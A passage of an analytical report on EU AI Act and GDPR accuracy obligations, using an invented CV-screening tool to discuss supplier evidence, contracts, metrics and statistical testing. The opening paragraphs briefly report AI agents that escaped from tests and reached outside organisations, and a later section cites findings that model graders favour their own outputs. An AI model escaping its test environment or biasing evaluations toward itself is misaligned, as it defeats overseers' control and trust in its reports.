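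The Commission hasn't yet opened formal proceedings, but it may do so in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing both companies' replies.

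Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing. They have a good textual argument. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. On this view, Article 55 doesn't yet apply to an unreleased model that escapes from a test.

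The people who spoke to Bloomberg disagreed, saying the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives them some support, since it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Both companies have also signed the Code, whose signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Article 2(8) doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act, although that phrase seems to refer to planned trials and not to tests that go wrong.

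If the models were already on the market, the research exclusion is a weak defence, because it covers only work before release. The defence is even harder to make for a company that already uses a model in its own operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model normally counts as being on the market once its maker builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

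If the models were unreleased and used only in tests, the companies seem to have the better argument. Article 55's reference to "development" would still have some meaning, since a supplier that later released such a model would have to account for what happened during its development. The companies might also object that the Commission had no power to fine them before 2 August, and that at least OpenAI's breach took place before then.

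The software company is unlikely to learn much about accuracy, whatever the outcome, because none of the reported questions is about how often a model's answers are wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, listed the issues in the requests as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

### False statements by ordinary chatbots

Article 15 doesn't cover ordinary chatbots, so people who object to false statements about themselves have relied on the GDPR. Its Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate. The organisation responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

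The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has used this principle against OpenAI at least twice. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI had declined to correct the date, saying this was technically impossible.

The other complaint concerns a much more damaging error. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* recounts that ChatGPT stated that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. The story was invented, but it contained his full name and details that resembled his real life. noyb complained to the Norwegian authority in March 2025. By October 2026 the case was with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI under the GDPR because the company has its European base in Dublin.

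Jansen thinks an invented statement's legal status as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. If a user asks for a horror story about a neighbour, the result is recognisably fiction. The Norwegian man's case looks different because the false claim came with a real name and plausible details, so a reader could easily have believed it.

Another question is what "every reasonable step" means for a language model. A company can correct a wrong date in a customer database by editing one field, but a model has no such field. The supplier can block certain outputs, which may also suppress true information about the person, or retrain the model, which is expensive and may not remove the error. OpenAI can point to its warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but noyb replies that a disclaimer doesn't make false personal data lawful. That seems right, since the GDPR has no exception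 for inaccurate data that comes with a warning.

The principle is narrower than a general duty of accuracy. It protects identifiable people, so it does not help someone who has received wrong tax advice from a chatbot. But it already applies to the CV tool. A candidate would find it hard to prove that a score of 62 out of 100 is inaccurate, because the score is an assessment. However, if the tool records that she has no degree when her CV lists one, she can ask the employer to correct the record under Article 16 of the GDPR.

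## Getting the evidence you need from the model supplier

From December 2027 the software company will have to show that its CV tool is accurate enough and keeps adequate logs. If it uses the language model over the internet, it sees little more than the text it sends and the text that comes back. It can't see what the supplier trained the model on, which tests the supplier ran, or whether the supplier changed something recently. If a change makes the model worse at reading Polish CVs, the software company is still responsible for the tool's scores.

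### What the supplier must hand over

Article 53 requires the supplier to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. Annex XI lists what the supplier must document for the AI Office and national authorities. Both annexes are in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, and they compare as follows:

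| Information | Annex XII: companies that build on the model | Annex XI: authorities, on request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended tasks, suitable systems, acceptable-use policy, release date, distribution, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Types and format of input and output | Yes, with maximum size | Yes |
| How to integrate the model | Yes, with software versions and links to outside hardware and software | Yes |
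| Training, testing and validation data | Type, origin and curation methods | Also the amount, scope, selection and measures to detect bias |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | No | Yes |
| Computing power and energy | No | Yes |
| Evaluation methods and results | No | In detail for models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing and fine-tuning | No | For models with systemic risk |

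Annex XII covers what a developer needs to connect the model but includes hardly anything about how well the model works. The software company would learn the maximum prompt length and the licence terms, but not how often the model misreads a date of employment.

However, Annex XII sets only a minimum. If the supplier knows that its model often misunderstands Polish job titles, the software company can argue that it needs this information to understand the model's limitations, even though the annex doesn't list it. The supplier may withhold trade secrets, but it would be hard to argue that a known weakness in Polish is a trade secret.

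The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the Code of Practice, combines the two annexes into one questionnaire and shows who receives each answer. For the software company, the most useful additions are the names of the model's public versions, any earlier model the supplier based it on, and the kinds of system the model is suitable or unsuitable for. The form has no item for evaluation results. Only authorities receive the descriptions of the languages in the training data and of measures against bias in that data.

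The form gives builders less than Annex XII requires on one point, the number of parameters. Only the AI Office gets the exact number, and everyone else gets a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. Like training compute, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how accurately a model reads CVs.

The right to request more information is more useful than the form. The Code's Transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) commits signatories to provide additional information if a builder needs it to understand the model or comply with the Act. The supplier must normally answer within 14 days, subject to trade secrets, and must publish a contact for such requests. It must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

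The software company could therefore ask for error rates on Polish documents. But if the supplier never tested Polish, it has none to send, and the Code doesn't clearly require it to run a new test for one customer. A supplier that has completed the form and answered reasonable questions also has a good defence under Article 53. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the member states' AI Board consider the Code an adequate way to show compliance.

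### The written agreement

Article 25(4) goes further than Article 53. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The assistance must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the Act doesn't define.

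The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies that the paragraph names. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, had already read the older wording as covering models, because a model is a component. The change is therefore mainly a clarification, but suppliers can no longer argue that the paragraph leaves models out.

Article 25(2) covers a different situation, in which a company becomes the provider of a system that someone else originally released. The employer would do this by turning a general chatbot into a CV screener. The original provider must then cooperate closely with the new one. The amended paragraph from the European Union specifies that this includes, where relevant:

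- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's obligations
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The software company can't normally rely on this list, because it has built its own system from a model. It can still use the list as a template for the agreement under Article 25(4), since it needs the same help as a company that takes over a finished system.

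Both paragraphs will apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus also added them to Article 99(4), so breaching them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small, medium-sized and "small mid-cap" companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Both sides must make an agreement, so the software company could also be fined if it has none.

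The new entry on fines refers to "providers and operators". A model supplier is a provider under the Act's definitions, but a company that supplies only a data set or a search service may be neither. Article 25(4) doesn't specify what happens if the two sides can't agree, or if the supplier offers a standard contract with very few commitments.

The software company may have no contract with the model supplier. Schnurr points out that many companies use models through a cloud service, which hosts models from several suppliers. The cloud company can promise to keep a model version available, but it may know no more than its customer about how the supplier trained or tested the model. The software company should ask the cloud company to obtain the same commitments from the supplier, or make its own agreement with the supplier.

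Open models raise a similar problem. Article 25(4) exempts third parties that publish tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. The exemption covers the publisher of an open-source library that extracts text from PDFs, but not the supplier of an open language model, even if Article 53(2) releases that supplier from preparing the Annex XII information.

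It's hard to see how this will work when a developer downloads a model from a public website and the supplier doesn't know it has a customer. The two sides could perhaps treat the licence as their written agreement, but open-source licences usually promise no assistance.

MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the AI Office planned guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. These would help, but they had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary model contract terms.

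### Suppliers that rule out high-risk use

The original provider has no duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers also have another reason to write such exclusions, because the Commission's draft guidelines would otherwise treat their multi-purpose systems as high-risk. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a note by the law firm Paul Weiss, applies this to language model APIs, the interfaces that let other companies' software use a model.

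Article 25(4) has no such exception. Read literally, it requires a supplier that forbids the use of its model for recruitment to make an agreement even with a software company that uses the model that way. The agreement would be of little practical use to the software company, which would be breaching the supplier's terms and could lose access to the model.

It's also debatable whether an API supplies only a model. If the supplier adds filters, tools and its own instructions, the result may be a general-purpose AI system. The software company would then arguably be changing that system's purpose, so Article 25(2) and its exception would apply as well.

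The software company should therefore read the supplier's current service terms, acceptable-use policy and Model Documentation Form before it builds anything. If these documents forbid evaluating job applicants, the company needs another supplier. The CV tool can meet a requirement that a person review employment decisions, because a recruiter decides whom to interview. If the documents conflict or don't mention recruitment, the company should get the supplier's written permission for CV scoring.

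### Evidence from closed and open models

The evidence a provider can show depends on whether its model is closed, meaning outsiders can only send it text, or open, meaning they can download its parameters. The most relevant study is *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* by Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), who worked with a bank's development and compliance teams on a system much like the CV tool. In that system, another firm's model reads CVs, scores applicants and helps produce a shortlist. The researchers turned the Act's requirements into questions for developers and gave examples of evidence that could answer them.

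To find out which parts of a CV affect the score, the company can document its prompts and run ablation tests if the model is closed. In an ablation test, it removes one item, such as the name of a university, and checks whether the score changes. With an open model, it can also analyse the calculations inside the model to estimate how much each item contributed. The company can look for discrimination without access to the model's parameters, either by comparing scores across groups of applicants or by having the model score invented applicant profiles.

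A company can run benchmarks on a closed model through its API and test for deterioration after a model change, although Punzi and colleagues also list these as extra evidence that open models allow. The advantages of an open model are that the company can inspect its internal calculations and keep the same copy for as long as it likes. The researchers acknowledge that even then, the company may not be able to explain how the model arrives at a score.

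The company can't inspect a closed model in this way, and Annex XII doesn't require the supplier to disclose its evaluation results or the reasons for its design choices. The company might discover that a two-year career break lowers a candidate's score by six points but be unable to find out why. It could then correct the prompt or withdraw the scoring, but it would struggle to explain the error to the employer or to an authority.

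Punzi and colleagues are right on their main point, which is that authorities can obtain information that the company responsible for the system can't. Annex XII isn't quite the strict subset of Annex XI that they describe, since software versions and maximum input size are only in Annex XII, but neither item is evidence of accuracy.

The researchers think contracts can narrow this gap but not close it. Suppliers have most of the technical knowledge and testing resources, and enough bargaining power to refuse. Trade secret protection also limits what they must disclose, and the AI Office has not yet published its model contract terms. In the meantime, the researchers refer to model clauses for public procurement, drafted with the Commission's support, and sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law.

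The argument is convincing as legal analysis, but the researchers did not test it by asking suppliers for evidence and recording the replies. They also used the 2024 text of the Act, so they don't consider the new fines. The fines should make suppliers less willing to refuse an agreement, but may have little effect on a supplier that agrees only to the bare minimum.

### The suppliers' objections

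Suppliers have reasons besides convenience for withholding information. Schnurr argues that uncertainty about what they must share could discourage investment. His paper was part of a project supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. He adds that suppliers might even stop serving providers of high-risk systems if the demands seem excessive, and that the losses would be greatest in fields where AI could do a lot of good, such as medicine. He also warns that applying high-risk duties in practice to every supplier of a general component would undermine the Act's system of risk levels.

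A detailed account of how to make a model fail also raises a security concern, because it helps attackers cause the same failures it helps customers avoid. A supplier that gave this account to thousands of customers could hardly expect to keep it secret.

These are good reasons to protect training methods, model parameters and instructions for defeating safeguards, but they are much weaker for most of the evidence the software company needs for its CV tool. Accuracy figures for Polish don't reveal how the supplier trained the model, and the software company could measure them itself through the API. Notice of a new version reveals even less. For more sensitive material, the two companies can sign a confidentiality agreement, or the supplier can let the software company inspect the documents without keeping a copy.

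Schnurr considers suppliers' help vital for compliance. He prefers principles-based guidance with worked examples to a fixed list for every product. This seems sensible for the law, but an individual contract should be much more specific.

### A contract for the CV tool

The software company may be too small to negotiate every term, so it needs to know what it will do if the supplier refuses:

| What to ask for | What to do if the supplier refuses |
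| --- | --- |
| A fixed version of the model, available for an agreed period | Rescore the same test CVs every week and investigate changes, or host an open model |
| Notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a version, for example 90 days | Record the model name returned with each answer, and keep a tested replacement ready |
| Evaluation results for every language in which candidates apply | Test each language with the company's own set of CVs |
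| An identifier for each request, so that both companies can find it later | Create an identifier in the tool and store the prompt, answer, time and settings with it |
| Limits on how long the supplier keeps CVs and answers, and on what it does with them | Use another supplier or host an open model |
| Help after an incident, including a named contact and preservation of records | Reproduce the error from the company's own logs, and suspend the function if the cause remains unclear |

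The version clause in the contract should identify a dated version of the model, because a supplier may replace the model while keeping the same product name. The clause should also say whether the supplier can change its filters or default settings. Otherwise the same CV could receive different scores a month apart, and the company would have no way to tell whether its own software or the supplier's was responsible.

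The clauses on retention and incidents can conflict. If the supplier deletes every CV after 30 days, candidates have better privacy, but the supplier can't help investigate a complaint that arrives after six months, so the software company should not depend on the supplier's copy. For recent incidents, the company should ask the supplier for a first reply within, say, five working days, because the company's own deadline for reporting a serious incident is normally 15 days.

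For accuracy, the main fallback is black-box testing, in which the software company judges the tool by its outputs without seeing inside the model. For example, it could take 400 CVs, copy each one with a two-year career break added, and score all 800 against the same job description. If the originals average 68 and the copies average 62, although the job doesn't require recent experience, the company has found a problem without the supplier's help. It can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

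Black-box testing gives better evidence for the CV tool than a supplier's general benchmark, because it covers the company's own prompts and the software around the model. But it can't show what the supplier does with candidates' data, so a refusal on retention should normally end the negotiations. It also can't rule out that the test CVs were in the model's training data, so the company should use CVs that have never been online.

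The company should keep its requests and the supplier's replies, including refusals. If an authority later asks why the technical documentation lacks certain information, these records will show that the company tried to get it, but they won't excuse an inaccurate tool. If neither the supplier's evidence nor the company's own tests show that the tool reads Polish CVs well enough, the company shouldn't sell it for Polish CVs.

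## Choosing, measuring and declaring accuracy

Whatever evidence the model supplier provides, the software company must decide how accurate its CV tool needs to be, test the tool, and tell the employer the results. The Act requires all this but gives very few instructions for doing it.

### What the Act requires

Article 15(1) requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Under Article 15(3), the provider must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. A metric is a defined measure of how often outputs are correct for a stated task and test set, so "90% accurate" means little without a description of the test. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

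The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which tells the European standards bodies what to write, defines accuracy broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task its developers designed it for. Statistical accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, is only one way to measure this.

Under Article 13(3)(b), the instructions must give the employer the level of accuracy the provider tested for, the level to expect in use, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and the kind of input the system needs. According to Recital 74, this information should be easy to understand and free of misleading statements.

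The technical documentation has to go further. The accuracy guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), picks out the relevant parts of Annex IV:

- Point 2(g) covers the testing procedures, the test data and its main characteristics, the metrics, and any potentially discriminatory effects. It also requires test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
- Point 3 covers the overall accuracy expected for the intended purpose, and accuracy for specific persons or groups.
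- Point 4 requires the provider to explain why its metrics suit this particular system.

Point 4 is short but deserves careful work, because a badly chosen metric can hide a tool's main weakness.

### What "appropriate" can mean

Under Article 8, providers must meet the requirements taking into account the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Comparing the system's accuracy with that of the people who would otherwise do the work is also useful, although Article 15 doesn't mention it.

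The purpose determines which errors matter most. The recruiter will probably notice if the CV tool shortlists an unqualified candidate, but may never open the CV of a qualified candidate it leaves out. The company should therefore care more about missing qualified candidates than about shortlisting a few weak ones.

The European Commission defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that people in the field accept as good practice. It doesn't necessarily include the latest experimental research, so the software company doesn't have to change models every time a better one appears. But if similar tools find 90% of qualified candidates and its own finds 80%, the company will have to explain the difference.

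AESIA recommends comparing a system with both reference models and trivial baselines, such as always predicting the most common answer. This is good advice, but the guide's example language models are LSTM, BERT and the first three versions of GPT, which are years out of date. Reasonable baselines for the CV tool would be a simple keyword search and, as one that is harder to beat, a current model with a plain prompt.

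To compare the tool with people, the company could ask recruiters to screen the test CVs at their normal speed, then check both sets of decisions against those of a careful panel. If the recruiters found only 70% of the qualified candidates, a tool that found 80% would compare well. But matching the average recruiter is weak evidence that the tool's level of accuracy is appropriate. Recruiters make different mistakes, so a candidate whom one overlooks may do well with another, while a tool sold to fifty employers can overlook her at all of them.

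The obvious criticism is that the provider chooses its own metric, test set and acceptable level of accuracy. For a CV tool, it also carries out the conformity assessment. It could run six tests and declare only the best result.

The Act limits the provider's freedom to choose accuracy metrics and levels. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance. The provider must also justify the metrics in the technical documentation and show the results to its customers, and an authority can dispute whether the level of accuracy is appropriate.

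This means providers can't do as they like, but it doesn't make their products comparable. If one company declares 90% accuracy and another declares 85%, each tested on different CVs, the second tool may still be better. Until there are common benchmarks, employers will have to ask for a trial on their own vacancies.

A standard could set stricter requirements, although companies also help write the standards. Commenting on the Commission's earlier request for standards, made in 2023, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) found it unclear how the Commission would check that standards serve the public interest when some participants' business models may conflict with it.

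### The draft standard has a new number

The European standard on accuracy is now prEN 18229-4 ("prEN" means it is a draft). Many documents still call it Part 2. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a bulletin on the European AI standards committee's work, listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 in February. By July, the committee had split the series differently. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3.

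The German standards body DIN gives accuracy its own entry, Part 4, in its project listing *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN began work on Part 4 on 4 August 2026, and robustness became Part 5 on the same day. The entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract is about transparency. A company that orders the accuracy draft by title will probably get the wrong document.

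Little is public about what Part 4 will require. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* has a short abstract, which lists planned terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. DIN lists no draft text, and ETUC notes that ongoing projects are confidential.

Under the Commission's request, the standard must require providers to select accuracy metrics and levels, declare them, measure them reliably and validate their effectiveness, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where justified, it must also set out metrics for measuring particular kinds of system against "suitably defined levels". The standard could therefore include numerical thresholds, but because it covers every sector, it seems unlikely to include one for recruitment.

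The timing isn't encouraging either. The European Commission's request, as issued, expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after DIN opened its project.

Two draft international standards may help more with testing. ISO/IEC 23282 covers how to select, carry out and interpret evaluations of systems that process language. ISO/IEC 4213 covers performance measurement for tasks such as classification and recommendation. Portail Qualité listed both as under development in July 2026. An earlier technical specification numbered 4213, on classification, has been available since 2022. None of the three documents is a harmonised standard yet.

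### Four kinds of error

A single score describes a text-generating tool poorly, because the tool produces several things that can be wrong. Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted screening into extracting information from the CV, encoding it in a form that software can compare, scoring, shortlisting and the recruiter's final decision. They note that only a few studies treat extraction as a separate component. This matters because an overall score doesn't show where an error began. Two errors can also cancel out, for example if the tool overlooks a degree but overrates the candidate's experience.

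The software company should measure at least four kinds of error separately:

| Error | Example | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction error | The CV gives a job's dates as 2019 to 2024, but the tool records 2019 to 2020 | Wrong fields, and CVs with at least one wrong field |
| Unsupported statement | The summary says that the candidate led a team, but the CV doesn't mention it | Statements without support in the CV, and CVs with at least one |
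| Wrong score | A qualified candidate scores 55 and misses the shortlist | Qualified candidates missed and unqualified ones shortlisted |
| Inconsistency | The same CV scores 68 and then 73, with a cut-off of 70 | CVs that move on or off the shortlist in repeated runs |

Extraction errors need both a per-field and a per-candidate measure because they come in clusters. Suppose the tool extracts ten fields from each of 200 CVs and gets 30 of the 2,000 fields wrong. The field error rate is 1.5% whether the errors affect 30 candidates, with one wrong field each, or only three, whose two-column CVs the tool misread entirely.

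The percentage of unsupported statements also depends on how much the tool writes. If one sentence in a ten-sentence summary is unsupported, the error rate is 10%. If the tool adds ten trivial but true sentences, the rate falls to 5%, although the recruiter reads the same unsupported sentence. Counting the CVs whose summaries contain unsupported statements avoids this problem.

Inconsistency is easy to miss because most tests run each question once. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as customer-service agents with simulated customers. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 60% of the time on a single try, but its rate of succeeding on all eight tries at the same task was below 25%.

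Those tasks took many steps and newer models are much more reliable, so a CV tool should do far better. The gap between the two figures is still a good reason to run each test more than once.

A simple test for the CV tool is to score 200 CVs five times each, with everything else unchanged. If 14 of them (7%) make the shortlist in some runs but not others, the outcome for those candidates depends partly on chance. The average change in score would be less informative, because three points make no difference to a candidate at 40 but can decide the outcome for one at 69.

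The lifecycle wording in Article 15(1) is mainly about performance over months and years, but it would be odd to say that a tool performs consistently if it gives different results for the same CV on the same day.

### A test with 1,000 CVs

To test the scores, the company needs CVs for which it knows the right answer. Two experienced recruiters can judge each CV against the job description without seeing the tool's score, and a third can decide where they disagree. This is better than using past hiring decisions, which include the employer's earlier mistakes and prejudices.

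The recruiters' agreement limits how precisely anyone can measure the tool, because some of its apparent errors will be cases on which sensible recruiters differ. Suppose the recruiters agree on 88% of the CVs and each considers 30% of the candidates qualified. They would agree on 58% by chance alone (0.3² + 0.7²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

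The test CVs must also be representative of the tool's intended use and separate from those the company used during development. AESIA warns that using test data to adjust a model's settings makes the model look more accurate than it is. The same applies to prompts, so if the company rewrites its prompt after each test until the score improves, it needs fresh CVs for the final test. In one of AESIA's examples, the provider keeps its data sets separate by giving each text an identifier calculated from its content. This method catches exact copies but would miss a copy of a CV with one date changed.

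Suppose the company tests the tool on 1,000 CVs, and the recruiters consider 300 of the candidates qualified. The tool shortlists 280, of whom 240 are qualified:

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortlisted | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| Not shortlisted | 60 | 660 | 720 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Three common metrics follow from the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (240 + 660) / 1,000 = 90%.
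- Precision is the share of shortlisted candidates who are qualified: 240 / 280 = 86%.
- Recall is the share of qualified candidates whom the tool finds: 240 / 300 = 80%.

The 90% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because a tool that rejected everyone would score 70%. Recall is more important here, and the tool misses one qualified candidate in five, or 600 people a month if the employer's 10,000 monthly applications resemble the test.

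A different sample of CVs would have given slightly different results. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the usual 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives an interval of about 88 to 92% for accuracy. Recall is less certain, at about 75 to 84%, because it is calculated from only the 300 qualified candidates. Both intervals account only for random sampling error, not for mistakes by the recruiters or a test set that doesn't resemble real applications.

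Choosing a cut-off by accuracy can make the tool worse for candidates. Suppose the company lowers the cut-off score from 70 to 60, and the tool now shortlists 400 people, of whom 276 are qualified. Recall rises to 92%, but accuracy falls to 85% because the shortlist contains more unqualified candidates. The recruiter reads 120 more CVs and finds 36 more qualified people. Many employers would accept the extra reading, but a company that looked only at accuracy would reject the lower cut-off.

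The results also depend on how many applicants are qualified. If only 10% are, and the tool otherwise behaves as in the test, its precision would fall from 86% to about 61%, so about two in five people on the shortlist would be unqualified. Accuracy would rise to 93%, because most decisions would be correct rejections of unqualified applicants. The instructions should therefore state the share of qualified candidates in the test.

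Other metrics suit other uses of the tool. In an invented example in AESIA's guide, a provider chooses discounted cumulative gain for a system that ranks employees for promotion. This metric gives more credit for good candidates near the top of the list. Its common form divides each candidate's relevance by log₂(position + 1), so a qualified person counts fully in first place but only half in third. The metric makes sense if a recruiter reads from the top and stops partway down, but it is a poor measure of how many qualified people the tool leaves out.

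If the tool also shows how confident it is, the company should check calibration, meaning whether that confidence matches the results. Of the candidates given an 80% chance of being qualified, about 80% should be. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into practical checks, and calibration is the only one it lists under accuracy and uncertainty. Calibration isn't enough on its own, though. If 30% of the candidates in the test were qualified, a tool that gave every candidate a 30% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the company tell them apart.

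Before release, the company may also want to know whether a new prompt is really better than the old one. It should run both versions on the same CVs and look only at the CVs that just one version gets right. Suppose there are 50 of these, and the new prompt is right on 32. Accuracy has risen by 1.4 percentage points, but if the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time. The improvement may be real, but the evidence for it is weak. This method is the exact form of McNemar's test, one of several tests that AESIA suggests.

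### Results for smaller groups

Overall figures can hide poor performance for some candidates. Suppose 30 of the 300 qualified candidates have had a career break of two years or more, and the tool finds 18 of them. Recall for this group is 60%, compared with 82% for the other 270.

With only 30 people, the simple formula for the interval is unreliable. Wilson's formula works better for small groups. With z = 1.96, it is

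(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The result is about 42 to 75%. The tool might miss a quarter of these candidates or more than half.

The gap between the groups may be real even though the interval is wide. If the tool's true recall were the same for both groups, a difference at least this unlikely would occur in about 0.7% of tests (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers). But the company has probably checked other groups too, and each extra check makes it more likely that some group will look bad by chance. With ten groups, the cautious Bonferroni correction would require a probability below 0.5%, which this result narrowly misses.

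The company should collect more CVs from people with career breaks rather than dismiss the result as "not significant". To measure a recall of 60% to within five percentage points, it would need about 370 qualified candidates from this group. About 90 would be enough to measure it to within ten points. Another random sample of a thousand wouldn't include that many, so the company has to look for these CVs deliberately.

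The company can also use the paired test from its negotiations with the supplier, in which it adds a career break to otherwise identical CVs. That test needs fewer people and comes closer to showing that the break itself causes the lower score. It doesn't replace testing with real CVs, because people with career breaks may also describe their work differently.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

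The tool writes perhaps ten statements about each candidate, so the test produces 10,000 statements. Checking them all by hand is expensive, so many companies would use a model grader, a language model that checks another model's output. The grader makes mistakes too, so the percentage of statements it flags isn't the tool's error rate.

Suppose the grader flags 8% of the statements. The company has also tried it on statements that people have already checked. It caught 90% of the real errors and cleared 95% of the sound statements, so it wrongly flagged the other 5%. If e is the true error rate, the flagged share is

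0.08 = 0.90e + 0.05(1 − e)

and therefore

e = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 3.5%

About 480 of the 800 statements the grader flagged were sound. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The estimated error rate depends heavily on how often the grader flags sound statements. The rate is 2.4% if the grader actually clears 94% of sound statements, and 4.7% if it clears 96%. A check on 200 sound statements couldn't distinguish these cases. A measured 95% would have an interval of about 91 to 97%, so the true error rate could be anything from zero to about 6%. Checking 2,000 sound statements and 300 real errors narrows that range to roughly 2 to 5%, though it would be somewhat wider in practice because errors in the same CV often occur together.

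The correction also assumes that the grader is equally reliable on the new statements. A grader the company has checked on English CVs may raise more false alarms on German ones, so the company needs a separate sample for each language.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) gives reasons for caution about model graders. It compared their verdicts with people's judgements of whether 1,200 model answers were correct. The graders struggled with questions they couldn't answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high. They did much better when given a correct reference answer written by a person. A weak grader with good human-written references agreed with people more than a stronger grader with machine-written ones. Today's models are considerably better, so the study's error rates are out of date, but its advice on reference answers is still sensible.

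Graders may also favour text they generated themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tended to score their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. The software company should therefore avoid using the tool's own model as the grader, and should have people check a random sample that includes statements the grader cleared.

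A grader can check the tool's summaries against the CV, which is easier than grading general knowledge. But the grader needs the original document. If it gets only the text the tool extracted, and the tool has attached one employer's dates to a job at another, the grader will mark the error as correct.

### The accuracy statement

The company can now write the part of the instructions for use that Articles 13 and 15 require. For the invented tool, it might read:

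> The tool compares CVs with a job description and shortlists candidates for a recruiter to consider. These results are for version 3.2 with its standard prompt, the language model version dated 14 September 2027 and a cut-off score of 70. A different cut-off will give different results. In October 2027, the provider tested the tool on 1,000 CVs in English and German for 20 office jobs. Two recruiters judged each CV without seeing its score, and a third settled disagreements. They considered 300 candidates qualified. The tool shortlisted 240 of these 300 (80%; 95% interval 75 to 84%), so it is likely to miss about one qualified candidate in five. Of the 280 candidates on the shortlist, 240 were qualified (86%; 81 to 89%). If fewer than 30% of applicants are qualified, the share of unqualified candidates on the shortlist is likely to be higher. Overall, 90% of decisions were correct (88 to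 92%). A tool that rejected everyone would have been correct for 70%. Among qualified candidates with a career break of two years or more, the tool shortlisted 18 of 30 (60%; 42 to 75%), so recruiters should not reject these candidates because of their score. In a separate test of 200 CVs, 14 (7%; 4 to 11%) moved on or off the shortlist when the tool scored each CV five times. About 3.5% of statements in the written summaries had no support in the CV (roughly 2 to 5%). The provider has not tested scanned CVs, other languages or jobs outside offices, so recruiters should not use the tool for these.

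The full test report, the reasons for choosing recall as the main metric, and the grader's own error rates belong in the technical documentation. A buyer should be suspicious of a statement that gives only the 90% figure, since the company must have had the other figures to calculate it.

The employer learns of the problem from the sentence about career breaks, but disclosure doesn't make the problem acceptable. If a larger test confirms the gap, the company will find it hard to argue that the tool is appropriately accurate for a purpose that includes these candidates. The scoring may also breach discrimination law where more women than men have taken such breaks. The company should run that test before it sells the tool, and correct the scoring if the gap is real.

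## Keeping outputs accurate after release

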